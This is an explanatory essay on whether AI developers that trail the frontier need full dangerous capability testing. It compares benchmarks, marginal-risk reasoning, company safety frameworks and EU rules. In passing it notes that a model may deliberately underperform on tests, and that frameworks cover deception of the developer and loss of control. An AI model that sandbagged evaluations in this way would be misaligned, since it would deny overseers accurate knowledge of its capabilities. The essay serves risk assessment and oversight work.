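# Whether AI developers behind the frontier need full dangerous capability testing

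## What the tests are and which developers trail

A dangerous capability test assesses whether an AI model can help cause severe harm, for example by guiding someone towards a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or acting autonomously in ways that people cannot easily stop. Developers of the most capable models run these tests around the time of release. The results help determine which safeguards a model needs (refusals, filters, account monitoring) and whether the developer releases it at all. The practice grew out of voluntary company policies, the earliest from September 2023, and California and the European Union have since written rules and guidance on it.

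People disagree about whether a developer whose models trail the best ones should have to test for dangerous capabilities as the leaders do, or whether that gap makes such testing unnecessary. In one week of November 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*, OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Cyber to approved security customers. The model had found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser during testing. The same week Baidu, a Chinese developer outside the leading group, released a lower-cost model with open weights, meaning that anyone can download, run and modify it. OpenAI has a safety framework, a published policy on which capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, surveyed such policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), and Baidu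 is not among the twelve companies it lists as having one. Baidu may still have run tests, but without a policy, outsiders have no stated standard to hold it to.

The frontier is the capability of the best models at a given date, and a trailing developer is one whose best model is measurably below it. The date matters a good deal. *Claude Opus 4.7*, an entry in the research institute Epoch AI's database of models, ranks that model third of 176 at its release in April 2026 and thirtieth of 240 in a later count.

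### Full and light testing

Full testing means testing for dangerous capabilities to the standard of the leading developers. That standard covers several risk areas and includes a serious effort to bring out what the model can do, comparison with human experts, outside testers and published results. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report by the Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' industry association, describes the usual process.

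To design a test, developers first work with specialists in, say, virology or network security to write out how an attack could unfold and who might attempt it. The policies that METR surveyed most often cover help with biological weapons, offensive cyber operations and the automation of AI research. Some companies add autonomous replication, mass persuasion or deception of the developer. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the purpose of this groundwork as measuring how much closer a model moves a particular actor to a particular harm. Someone who learns about uranium enrichment from a model, for example, would still need centrifuges.

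Automated benchmarks come next because they are quick. Some test knowledge. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy has questions related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons, and LAB-Bench covers practical biology research. Others test the model as an agent, with tools and a goal. In SWE-bench, for instance, the model has to resolve real software problems from GitHub. If a new model scores consistently below an older one that has already passed a fuller assessment, the developer may stop there. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, calls this a relative capability assessment and considers it usually enough for models below the frontier, provided that the older model was safe without safeguards or the new one has safeguards similar to the older model's.

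A benchmark score also depends on elicitation, the tester's effort to bring out the most a model can do through prompting, tools or further training. The company Artificial Analysis (2026) ranks models on a composite of nine benchmarks. Claude Opus 5.5, which led the ranking in October 2026, scored 58 at its highest effort setting and 35 at its low one. A tester who tried only the low setting would have placed it three points above DeepSeek's model.

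When benchmarks are inconclusive, developers test the model on the steps that stop most would-be attackers, which the Forum calls bottlenecks. If specialists think the bottleneck for novices is laboratory skill, developers test whether the model can supply it, and experts judge its answers or attempt the same tasks for comparison. The most expensive tests simulate a large part of the attack with human participants, only some of whom have the model. The difference in success between the two groups is the uplift that the model provides.

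Such trials can overturn the impression that cheaper tests give. CSIS describes one study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with participants who had only the internet. Another trial put 153 participants in a real laboratory and found that mid-2025 models had no significant effect on whether they completed the multistage work. Full testing can lower a risk estimate as well as raise it, at least for the models and tasks tested.

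Outside testers check the developer's work because the developer has an interest in finding no dangerous capabilities. The results usually appear in a system card, the document published with a model.

Light testing consists of a few cheap benchmarks, or of none aimed at dangerous capabilities. It leaves out the human trials, the experts and most of the elicitation, so a low score is hard to interpret. The model may lack the ability, or it may have refused the question, deliberately underperformed or needed better prompting. Benchmarks can also miss a new kind of skill. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that a model able to assist with laboratory work in a new way, such as through images or video, could warrant thorough assessment even if it scores below the frontier on general benchmarks.

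### Three measures of distance

People usually judge whether a developer trails by a general index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. Epoch AI publishes one called the Epoch Capabilities Index, scaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Only the differences between models' scores are meaningful.

Distance from the frontier can also be measured as a lag, the time between a frontier model reaching a level of capability and a trailing model reaching it. Epoch AI finds that the top of its index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so a gap of *g* points corresponds to roughly 12*g*/14 months, and ten points to between eight and nine months. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, released in April 2026, scores 149.7 on the index, about level with GPT-5 from August 2025, which suggests a lag of about eight months. But the 90% interval around that score runs from 146.9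 to 156.9, and the upper end would put it level with Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released in the same month.

Training compute, the amount of arithmetic that goes into making a model, is a third measure. Unlike a benchmark score, a developer can estimate it before the model exists. Outsiders have more trouble estimating it. Epoch's table lists an estimate of 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations for DeepSeek-V4-Pro but has no figure for GLM-5.2, a Z.ai model that scores three points higher. Compute also quickly becomes outdated as a proxy for capability because better training methods get more out of the same amount, so a developer can be far behind on compute but much less far behind on capability.

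Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may score low on a general index and still be very capable in its field, and it keeps a separate index for cyber skills. It also sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models tune them more aggressively to benchmarks. If so, the real gap would be larger than the published one.

### Where the developers stood in late 2026

The table shows Artificial Analysis's ranking of models on 27 October 2026, based on version 5 of its Intelligence Index. Each model is ranked at the effort setting listed.

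| Developer | Highest-placed model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 57 |
| Google | Gemini 4 Argon | 50 |
| Meta | Muse Wonder | 50 or below |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 46 |
| DeepSeek | V4.1 Flash | 32 |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.3 | 32 |
| xAI, Mistral, Amazon | outside the first six | 50 or below |

DeepSeek and Z.ai were 26 points behind the leader and below Claude Haiku 5.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, at 36. Moonshot was much closer to the leader. The entries marked "50 or below" are upper bounds. Anthropic and OpenAI held the first five places and Google the sixth, so no other developer can have scored above 50.

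Older or narrower rankings help place the developers without exact scores. xAI was near the top in July 2026, when Artificial Analysis ranked models together with the coding tools that run them. Grok 4.5 scored 76, compared with 80 for the leader and 69 for Meta's Muse Spark 1.1. Amazon looks further back. *Amazon Nova 2*, from the unofficial tracker LabIndex, gives Nova 2 Pro a score of 36 on version 4.0 of the Intelligence Index. The technology news site The Decoder reported that the best models reached 50 on that version when it came out in January 2026. Mistral is the hardest to place. Mistral Large 4 scored 13.9% on one of the tests in *DAYJOB*, a collection from the data vendor Surge AI. That was slightly ahead of models from Meta, xAI, Moonshot and Z.ai, but a single test with such low scores is weak evidence of general capability.

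Which developers trail, and by how much, depends on the test. On the previous version of the Intelligence Index, the best open-weight model trailed the leader by 3 points. On version 5, which relies more on private test questions, the gap was 12. The model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot had not yet released. It beat every other model on one of the nine component tests, Terminal-Bench 4.0, with 67%. On Terminal-Bench-Science, which sets scientific research tasks, it scored 34%, compared with 63% for GPT-6 Astra and 13% for DeepSeek's model. A developer that trails by a wide margin overall can still lead in a particular skill, and the command-line work that Terminal-Bench requires is relevant to cyberattacks.

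User votes rank the developers in yet another order. Arena, a site where people compare anonymous answers, placed Meta's Muse Wonder fourth overall in the last week of November, above every Anthropic model, with no OpenAI model in the top ten. On its front-end web development board, Moonshot scored 1683, DeepSeek 1659 and xAI 1639, against 1822 for the leading Claude model. The Chinese technology site IT之家, which reported these figures in *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), cautions that votes reflect what users like rather than what models can do. They are therefore poor evidence about dangerous capabilities.

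PYMNTS reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached 65 on the Intelligence Index in November, although the blogger thezvi noted in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that it tied with its rivals at 62 when run at a setting below the maximum. If the scores are comparable with October's, Moonshot's unchanged model went from 12 points behind the top score to 19 in about a month.

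### Marginal risk, absolute risk and the baseline

The claim that a trailing model is safe because better ones exist is about marginal risk, the risk a model adds to a stated baseline. Absolute risk is the total risk of harm. Suppose that a town has nine fireworks shops and 50 firework injuries a year, and that a tenth shop brings the number to 51. The absolute figure is 51, and the tenth shop's marginal contribution is one injury if the baseline is the town with nine shops. The same shop might have added 20 injuries in a town with no other fireworks shops, so its marginal risk depends on the choice of baseline.

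The choice of baseline matters just as much for AI models, and developers have chosen differently. CSIS wants tests to measure the risk a model adds to the tools an actor already has. If those tools include today's best models, the baseline rises with every frontier release, and a trailing model's marginal risk may shrink towards zero. OpenAI's threshold for "High" biological and chemical capability, as METR quotes it, compares the model's help for novices with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind's corresponding threshold uses a world without generative AI as its baseline. A model can count as dangerous against either of these fixed baselines even when a stronger one is already on the market. The criterion in Meta's framework is whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, which seems to leave more room for the argument that the help exists elsewhere.

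### The Seoul commitments

A few developers, including OpenAI, had published safety frameworks before the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024. At the summit, sixteen companies of very unequal capability, from Amazon to the Korean developer Naver, agreed in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments to publish policies on how they would test for severe risks and reduce them. Four more companies joined later. By December 2025, METR had counted twelve published policies, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Amazon and xAI, and of smaller developers such as Cohere and G42. Mistral, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai were not on METR's list.

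The twelve documents require quite different amounts of testing. Nine set capability thresholds. Only seven, not including xAI's, commit the developer to eliciting a model's full capabilities during tests. Cohere's framework concentrates on malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory outputs and insecure code. METR does not list biological weapons among the risks the framework covers.

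## The case that trailing developers can test lightly

Full testing takes money and time, and is worth doing only if the results could change how much harm a model does. The case for light testing is that a trailing developer's results usually could not change this. If a would-be attacker can already get better help from another company's model, a weaker model gives that person nothing new, whether or not its developer tests it fully.

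### Four premises

In its strongest form, the argument rests on four claims about a new model:

1. The model is less capable than models that already exist, including at the tasks that matter for severe harm.
2. It will stay less capable than the best available models for as long as people use it.
3. Harmful users can already get the stronger models' help, despite any safeguards.
4. If the developer is wrong about any of this, it can correct the mistake after release.

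If all four are true, the model adds almost no risk, and its developer only needs to confirm that the model trails the frontier. A few cheap benchmarks may be enough for that.

The argument depends on all four premises. A model could score far below the leading models on general benchmarks but still be better at designing toxins, for example, so the leading models would not offer the same help. A model that trails at release could also catch up later if users retrain it or give it better tools. If the leading models refuse to help with weapons but a trailing model does not, an attacker may get the most help from the trailing model.

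The chance to correct a mistake matters because the other claims are estimates, which some developers will get wrong. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can add filters, block users or withdraw the model. Once it has published the weights, it can stop offering downloads but cannot recall the copies people already have, as Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues point out in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024).

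### The added risk as a formula

The argument can be written as a short formula. Let *B* be the capability that a harmful user can already obtain, from any source. Let *a* be the new model's accessible capability, meaning the help that such a user can in fact get from it once its safeguards are counted. *R* is the risk to the public at a given level of capability, and it never falls as capability rises. Then:

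added risk = *R*(max(*B*, *a*)) − *R*(*B*)

The formula takes the larger of *B* and *a* because an attacker with two sources of help will use the better one. If the new model is no more helpful than what the attacker already has (*a* ≤ *B*), the two terms are equal and the added risk is zero. If it is more helpful, the added risk is the rise in *R* between *B* and *a*. A small step past *B* can therefore add a lot of risk if it gets novices past an obstacle that used to stop most of them.

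Suppose, using invented numbers, that the world can expect one serious attack per decade when harmful users have capability 40 on a scale from 0 to 100, two when they have 50, and five when they have 60. If an existing model already raises them to 60, a trailing developer adds no risk by releasing a model that could raise them only to 50. Now suppose the company behind the existing model improves its safeguards, so that the best help harmful users can get elsewhere raises them only to 40. The trailing model then increases the expected number of attacks from one per decade to two, although neither model's score on any capability benchmark has changed.

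*B* can therefore be lower than the frontier. A leading model might have a capability of 80 but give harmful users help only at level 40. The case for light testing works only where this gap is small.

The formula describes a single moment, so it doesn't account for how long an error lasts before it is corrected. If the developer in the example notices its mistake and withdraws the model after a month, the expected harm is 1/120 of an attack. With open weights, the expected harm keeps growing until defences improve or people stop using the model. The formula also reduces capability to one number and leaves out price and convenience, which could affect how many people attempt an attack.

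### How to assess marginal risk

Kapoor and colleagues give the fullest account of how to assess marginal risk. They were writing about open-weight models, not trailing developers, and asked how much open models add to the risk of misuse beyond closed models or older tools such as web search. Their method has six steps. The analyst first describes the threat, including the attackers and their resources, then estimates the risk without open models, and then assesses how well existing defences deal with that risk. The fourth step is to look for evidence that open models make the risk worse. The last two are to consider how easily society could defend against the extra risk and to state the uncertainties and assumptions.

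Comparing a model with what people can already get without it can change the conclusion about its risk. Open language models can give accurate information about pathogens that might cause a pandemic, but the same information is on the internet. Kapoor and colleagues cite two studies in which language models did not significantly improve access to the information needed for a biological attack, compared with the internet alone.

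They also work through two cases in detail. They judge the marginal risk of open models to be low when attackers use AI to search for software vulnerabilities. Attackers have long had fuzzers, programs that feed software many unusual inputs until something breaks, and defenders can use AI to find and patch the same flaws. They judge the marginal risk to be considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent, because users can retrain an open image model to depict a particular person and can easily remove its guardrails. Closed image generators already existed, but open ones still added risk because the developers of closed generators could enforce guardrails.

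A trailing developer can reuse this method more safely than its conclusions. The judgement about software vulnerabilities dates from February 2024 and assumes that defenders will keep their better access to the best tools and that the balance between attack and defence will not shift dramatically as models improve. OpenAI's restrictions on GPT-6 Cyber are consistent with the first assumption, but the Firefox flaws that the model found make the second less certain.

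Kapoor and colleagues reviewed seven earlier studies of misuse and found the risk analysis incomplete in six. They concluded that research had not yet established how much risk open models add, not that these models are generally safe, and they called for more research. A developer that skips dangerous capability tests because its marginal risk is low is skipping part of the work needed to show that. Kapoor and colleagues also acknowledge that their method cannot account for risks that nobody has thought of yet.

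### Leaders' tests as a warning

Trailing developers have an advantage because another developer has usually reached the same capabilities first. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, attribute this to the rapidly falling cost of training a model to a given standard. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of pictures, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. The cost fell because chips provided more computation per dollar and better algorithms needed less computation.

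They write a model's performance *p* as *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*)), where *i* is the money spent on computing, *f*ₕ converts money into operations and *f*ₐ converts operations into performance. As both conversions improve, a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can reach it. But a given budget also buys more performance, so the largest spenders reach higher levels. If a dangerous capability appears above some level of performance, the largest spenders will normally reach it first, followed by medium-sized companies and eventually individuals.

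Full tests of frontier models can show everyone in advance what the next tier of developers will be able to build. Governments and companies can use that time to prepare, for example by having the most advanced models find software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. Testing for the same capability again when a smaller company catches up provides less new information. On this basis, Pilz and colleagues conclude that oversight of the largest spenders helps address the most severe risks "at least for a time".

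How far a trailing developer can rely on the leaders' tests depends on the results. If thorough tests of a stronger model found no dangerous capability, a weaker model of the same general kind probably has none either, and light testing seems reasonable. If the tests did find one, the trailing developer's own models are likely to reach it too, and the developer still needs to find out when. The leader may also have responded by adding strong safeguards, which would lower *B* and make the trailing model matter more.

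Pilz and colleagues do not treat the leaders' tests as sufficient for everyone else. They want governments to prepare for dangerous capabilities to become widely available, and perhaps to restrict the spread of the worst ones. They also give two reasons why the leaders' tests might not provide a warning. Without rigorous testing, the leaders may miss a capability in their own models, and a specialised model may become dangerous with very little computing power. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth of the training compute of GPT-3, a language model from the same year, and similar tools could help someone design a biological weapon. A small developer of such a tool would have no earlier tests of a larger general model to rely on.

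### The cost of full testing

The most practical argument for light testing is that thorough testing takes a lot of time, money and computing power. Outside testers were already struggling to keep up with the leading developers in July 2026, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. Some said they had days to study a model before its release, down from weeks. Larger tests used so much computing power that good cybersecurity benchmarks were becoming too expensive to build. Testers often shared a single connection to the model, with capped use, so they could not run every test they wanted in the time they had.

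Building a single benchmark can be very expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a harder version of a popular cybersecurity test, in which models would have to find and exploit serious flaws that nobody had published. To build it responsibly, he said, his company would have to buy details of such flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, in competition with the Russian and North Korean governments. Twenty flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million, not including the cost of running models on the test.

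A large company can absorb the costs of full testing more easily than a small one. If every developer had to pay them, some small developers might release fewer models or give up altogether, even though their models may add little risk. Skilled testers are also scarce, and testing trailing models leaves them less time for frontier models, where they are more likely to discover something new. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) says that sorting risks by severity and scale lets companies allocate resources in proportion to likelihood and impact. By that standard, developers should spend very little of their testing budget on a model that adds almost no risk.

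This is a good reason to set priorities, but it does not establish that any particular model is safe. Excusing trailing developers might not help testers at the frontier much either. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that the short deadlines, limited access and expensive benchmarks all stem from companies giving testers access voluntarily. Developers could also share some of the expense, since several can use the same benchmark once somebody has built it.

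### Runaway AI research

Some threats may require more computing power than most trailing developers have. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* describes a scenario in which AI speeds up AI development until new capabilities appear faster than the company can evaluate them. For this to happen, a developer would need a model that can do much of a researcher's work and enough chips to run many copies of it and test their ideas. Pilz and colleagues suggest that large spenders would benefit most from such automated researchers because they could deploy more of them and more capable ones. Scott Alexander writes in the Astral Codex Ten post *Open Questions On Open Weights* that people who download an open-weight model can use it but cannot improve on it the way a frontier developer could.

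If that is right, a small trailing developer has good reason to test less for the ability to automate AI research. It has no such reason to skip tests for help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, since one person with one copy of a model might be able to misuse it in those ways. The reasoning also doesn't cover every trailing developer. Pilz and colleagues list Meta and Amazon among the companies that design their own AI chips, and a company with that much hardware could quickly close a capability gap if it found a better way to train its models.

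### Who makes the argument

Among developers, Meta has come closest to putting the argument in writing. The first version of its safety framework, published in February 2025 (Meta, 2025), applied to models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". A model clearly below the frontier was therefore outside its scope, although Meta said it also ran evaluations that the framework did not cover. Meta reserved its highest risk level, "critical", for a model that would "uniquely enable" a scenario that could lead to catastrophe. Meta would stop developing such a model if it could not reduce the risk.

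In *Meta's Frontier AI Framework*, the advocacy group Center for AI Policy asked what "uniquely" meant if another company's model could do the same thing. If a model did not count as uniquely enabling a harm that another model could also enable, a trailing model could rarely be critical, because a stronger one would usually have reached that capability first. But even the first version of Meta's framework also said Meta would hold back a model that gave "significant uplift" towards one of the scenarios until it had reduced the risk.

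In April 2026, Meta replaced this framework with one that *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) calls "more rigorous". The new version keeps the phrase "uniquely enable" in only one part of its definition of critical risk.

| | First framework (version 1.1, 2025) | Current framework (version 2, 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Critical risk | The model would uniquely enable a threat scenario | Continued development could substantially contribute to a scenario, or release could uniquely enable one |
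| High risk | The model gives significant uplift towards a scenario | Release could substantially contribute to a scenario |
| What makes a harm "net new" | Nobody could cause it with existing tools and resources | Nobody could cause it with existing tools and resources, leaving out general-purpose AI |

The last row matters most for trailing developers. Under the old wording, Meta could have counted a competitor's chatbot as an existing tool, so a harm the chatbot already made possible would not have counted as new. The current wording rules that out. Meta still compares each model with similar ones from other companies, but it also tests for dangerous capabilities. Its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* covers chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, even though Meta trailed the leaders.

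The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Amazon and Meta, accepts part of the reasoning. It considers safety frameworks especially valuable where a model creates "heightened marginal risk" and is more than "a similarly effective alternative to existing tools". Its example of an existing tool is a search engine, though, not a competitor's model. The Forum also leaves open whether developers should use a fixed baseline or a moving one. A fixed baseline could put careful developers at a disadvantage if others proceed with weaker safeguards, while a moving one could let the overall risk gradually increase. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that several developers' frameworks allow comparisons with competitors.

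Other developers may act as the argument would allow, but that is not enough to attribute it to Mistral, Cohere, xAI or Amazon. Mistral is absent from METR's list and Cohere's policy is narrow. Both facts could reflect a belief that trailing models add little risk, but they could also reflect a small budget or doubts about catastrophic risk in general. xAI and Amazon have policies, but having one does not commit them to the view that a trailing developer can test lightly.

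In discussing whether governments should ban open weights, Alexander defends something close to two of the premises. He estimates that the best open models trail the closed frontier by about six months and expects that to continue. If the closed models are under control and the open ones are dangerous, he argues, the world will have those six months to prepare. As for human misuse, he expects AI to make small attacks somewhat worse before it makes enormous ones possible, and thinks the first few deaths or billion-dollar hacks would prompt governments to act.

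He accepts that this could fail for biological weapons, because attempts are so rare and AI improves so quickly that a large attack might come without a smaller one first as a warning. He describes himself as neutral on open weights and doesn't say how much their developers should test, so his essay supports the idea that society can recover from some mistakes more than it supports light testing.

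METR's *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework* provides for low-cost evaluations while a company's models are "substantially behind" the leading models or any hazardous ones, and for more thorough tests once they no longer are.

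## The case for light tests with a trigger for full ones

A developer that was behind the frontier last year may not be behind with its next model. People who take the middle position accept that a lag can justify light testing, but only as long as the light tests keep confirming the lag. The developer chooses a trigger, meaning a result or fact that will require full testing, and checks each new model against it.

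A company has to choose the trigger in advance. Once it has a finished model and a launch date, it has reasons to interpret a worrying score favorably, and a threshold it published a year earlier makes this harder. Early warning also gives the company time to prepare. Full testing requires specialists, outside testers and safeguards, and a company that starts looking for them only when its model turns out to be dangerous may be tempted to release the model anyway.

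Until something triggers full testing, the developer spends little more than it would on light testing alone. How well this protects the public depends on where the trigger is set and what the light tests measure. Existing policies and laws differ a good deal on both.

### METR's template

The most detailed version is METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template that companies can adopt. It lets a developer treat a model as safe from catastrophic misuse without full tests if three conditions hold.

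The first is that the model stays below a general capability threshold, which METR sets a little under the best models of early 2024. The model has to score below the threshold on every benchmark, and the sample benchmarks cover question answering, mathematics and programming. METR leaves the thresholds blank but lists the scores of well-known models beside them as a guide, such as GPT-4o's 85.7% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. The guide is somewhat loose because it also includes scores from o1, which OpenAI released late in 2024. A company that used o1's scores as its thresholds would allow itself most of an extra year of progress.

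The model must also score below what METR calls pre-hazard thresholds on cheap benchmarks that are closer to the dangerous capabilities themselves. For biology, METR suggests ProtocolQA, the part of LAB-Bench on laboratory protocols. Human experts score 79% on it and GPT-4o scored 57.4%, and the developer is supposed to set its threshold well below both. For cyberattacks, METR suggests eyeballvul, which tests whether a model can find vulnerabilities in software. For automating AI research, it suggests LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark.

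Finally, the developer must not have specially trained the model on chemical or biological data, such as biological sequences. The other two conditions could miss a model built for biological design, since it could do badly at general knowledge and programming. METR adds that such models may need evaluations that are not in the template.

The developer must also work out scaling laws, which relate a model's scores to the computing power used to train it, and use them to forecast how much more computing power would take a model over each threshold. Every three to six months, it gives its scores and forecasts to an outside auditor, and it publishes the scores with each release. If any condition fails, full testing begins at once.

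### An invented developer

Suppose a company called Fernhill adopts the template, fills in the blanks with the thresholds below, and trains its first model with 2 × 10²⁴ operations. Everything in this example is hypothetical except the reference scores.

| Benchmark | Reference score | Fernhill's threshold | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | GPT-4o: 85.7% | 80% | 74% | 76% |
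| MATH (mathematics) | GPT-4o: 76.6% | 65% | 55% | 59% |
| HumanEval (programming) | GPT-4o: 91.0% | 80% | 70% | 73% |
| ProtocolQA (laboratory protocols) | GPT-4o: 57.4% | 45% | 41% | 47% |
| BioLP-Bench (laboratory protocols) | GPT-4o: 20% | 15% | 11% | 13% |
| eyeballvul (software flaws) | Claude 3 Opus: 14.1% | 8% | 5% | 6% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: 48.8% | 35% | 30% | 33% |

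The first model scores below every threshold, and Fernhill releases it after light tests. Under Fernhill's scaling law for ProtocolQA, the score rises ten points with each tenfold increase in compute. The model is four points below that threshold, so Fernhill expects to reach it with about 2.5 times as much compute (10^(4/10)), or 5 × 10²⁴ operations. It expects to need more compute than that to reach the thresholds on the other benchmarks.

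The second model uses only 3 × 10²⁴ operations, and the forecast for ProtocolQA is 43%. But Fernhill has improved its training methods and added many scientific papers to the data, and the model scores 47%. The other six scores are still below their thresholds, but Fernhill must tell its chief executive, auditor and staff that full testing now applies.

To pass the full tests, Fernhill has to find tasks that anyone with the dangerous capability could do and show that the model cannot do them. Fernhill has to try as hard to get the model to succeed as an attacker with the weights would, which includes retraining it to attempt harmful tasks. For biology, Fernhill might measure how much the model helps non-experts with harmless laboratory work that resembles weapons work. An internal committee and an outside organisation then decide which capabilities the evidence rules out. If they cannot rule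 one out, Fernhill must add the safeguards that the capability calls for or stop development and release until it can.

If the tests find that the model gives no meaningful help, Fernhill can release it, but must repeat the process at least every six months, and sooner if it trains a model with four times the effective compute of the last one it tested. (Effective compute counts better algorithms as if they were extra computing power.) Fernhill can sometimes save effort by comparing a model's general capabilities with those of another that has already been through the tests. The template doesn't describe a way to return to light testing.

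The second model's score was a false alarm that was expensive for a small company. METR knowingly accepts such costs. It calls simple benchmarks "only an approximate proxy" for risky capabilities, so it wants developers to set the thresholds conservatively. The example also shows that a forecast can't replace the tests, because Fernhill's scaling law accounted for more compute but not for better data.

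### Microsoft's screening

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework*, revised in February 2026, also has a light stage of testing and a deeper one. Microsoft first screens models for six general abilities it regards as precursors of dangerous ones: general reasoning, scientific and mathematical reasoning, reasoning over long texts, spatial understanding, autonomy (including planning and tool use), and advanced software engineering. It screens during and after the main training run, after later training and before deployment, then at least every six months. Only a model that shows "frontier capabilities" gets a deeper assessment.

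The deeper assessment resembles full testing. Microsoft retrains the model or gives it better tools to bring out its dangerous abilities, involves outside experts where it considers this appropriate, and rates the model low, medium, high or critical for each risk. For example, a model rates high for weapons if it gives someone with a general scientific education meaningful help towards creating a known biological threat. Microsoft cannot deploy a model rated high or critical until safeguards bring the rating down. Microsoft also tracks loss of control and harmful manipulation, but is still researching how to test for them.

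Microsoft screens first because it develops and uses many models, a lot of them built for speed and efficiency. Assessing them all in depth would take too much time for little benefit. METR's template would save the same effort, but METR wants light tests of biology and hacking from the start, while Microsoft relies on tests of general abilities for the first warning. Microsoft's screening could therefore miss a model that, like Fernhill's second, is unusually good at laboratory protocols and mediocre at everything else. Microsoft says general benchmarks are the most useful indicator at present and that it intends to move towards testing for the dangerous capabilities directly.

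The choice of benchmarks may also affect whether a model gets the deeper assessment. Microsoft uses a benchmark only if the best models typically score below 70% on it, because an easier one would not separate strong models from very strong ones. As the best models improve, Microsoft has to replace old benchmarks with harder ones. A trailing model might score 60% on the old benchmark, close to the leaders, and 20% on its replacement, far behind them, without becoming any less capable. Microsoft's framework sets no score at which a model counts as having frontier capabilities, so outsiders cannot tell whether such a model would still get the deeper assessment.

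Since the 2026 revision, Microsoft has screened models covered by the frontier AI laws of the European Union, California or New York. It also screens any model it has retrained using more than a third of the compute that went into the original. If it does not know the original figure for another company's model, it uses a threshold of a third of 10²⁵ operations. Its general AI governance programme covers all other models. Which models the framework covers therefore depends heavily on the thresholds in those laws.

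### Magic's coding threshold

Magic, a start-up that develops AI for programming, adopted a simpler trigger. Its *AGI Readiness Policy*, which METR quotes, set the threshold at a score of 50% on LiveCodeBench at the end of a training run. Once a model passed that score, Magic would have to add a full set of dangerous capability tests to its policy before developing the model much further or releasing it. If the tests weren't ready, Magic would stop development until they were.

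The stopping rule is the strongest part of Magic's policy. Any delay in testing after the trigger would hold up the company's main product, so it has a reason to build the tests early. But the trigger is narrow. The policy named biological weapons, cyberattacks, AI research and autonomous replication as potential threats, and the company would use one coding benchmark to decide when to test for all of them. That is reasonable for a company whose models mostly write code, as long as their other abilities improve at about the same rate as their coding.

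A threshold of 50% also needs a date range if the benchmark adds new problems, because the same score can mean different things in different years. According to METR's template, the 48.8% that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored on LiveCodeBench came from problems dated April to June 2024.

Nobody outside Magic has been able to see its policy in operation. In December 2025, METR still listed the policy and placed the company among those that had not yet trained and deployed frontier models. According to *Magic.dev* (2026), from the tool directory SuperFreshAI, Magic had no public product in June 2026. A model could have scored above 50% inside the company without outsiders knowing. METR's requirement that an auditor see the scores every few months would deal with this.

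Naver, whose policy METR also quotes, bases its trigger on how much a model has improved rather than how capable it is. It aims to assess its systems for loss of control every quarter, and sooner if performance has increased sixfold. It uses computing power as one indicator of performance. The sixfold trigger would catch a sudden jump, but a developer that improved steadily would never set it off, however capable its models became, and would depend on the quarterly assessments.

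### The European Union's definition

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties for general-purpose AI on models "with systemic risk". *Article 51* of the Act puts a model in this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that "match or exceed" those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The first version of Meta's framework defined its scope in almost the same words. Taken literally, this wording excludes every model behind the frontier, even if the model is dangerous.

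In practice, the Act reaches further, because it presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations in total. A trailing developer with a large budget can easily exceed that. According to the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge (2025), the developer may then contest the presumption by showing that its model's capabilities do not present a systemic risk. Lagging behind the frontier can therefore be part of its defence, but does not exempt it automatically. This fits the middle position well, because the developer has to produce the evidence.

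Regulators cannot rely on the presumption for models trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations. Epoch AI's estimate for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 9.7 × 10²⁴, is 3% below that threshold, and no outside estimate is accurate enough to show which side the model is on. The Commission can still classify a model under the threshold if it decides that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent. *Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models with Systemic Risk*, published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, lists the number of parameters, the training data and the compute as the first criteria. The firm's copy of one of the Act's explanatory passages, *Recital 111*, also includes models with a significant impact on the EU market because of how widely people use them, so a trailing model with a hundred million users could qualify.

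### The reference-model route

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) sets out how developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models with systemic risk can meet their duties. Signing is voluntary, and this safety and security chapter concerns only what the European Commission's *GPAI code of practice* page calls "the small number of providers of the most advanced models". Signatories run light tests at set points during development and a full assessment before they put a model on the market.

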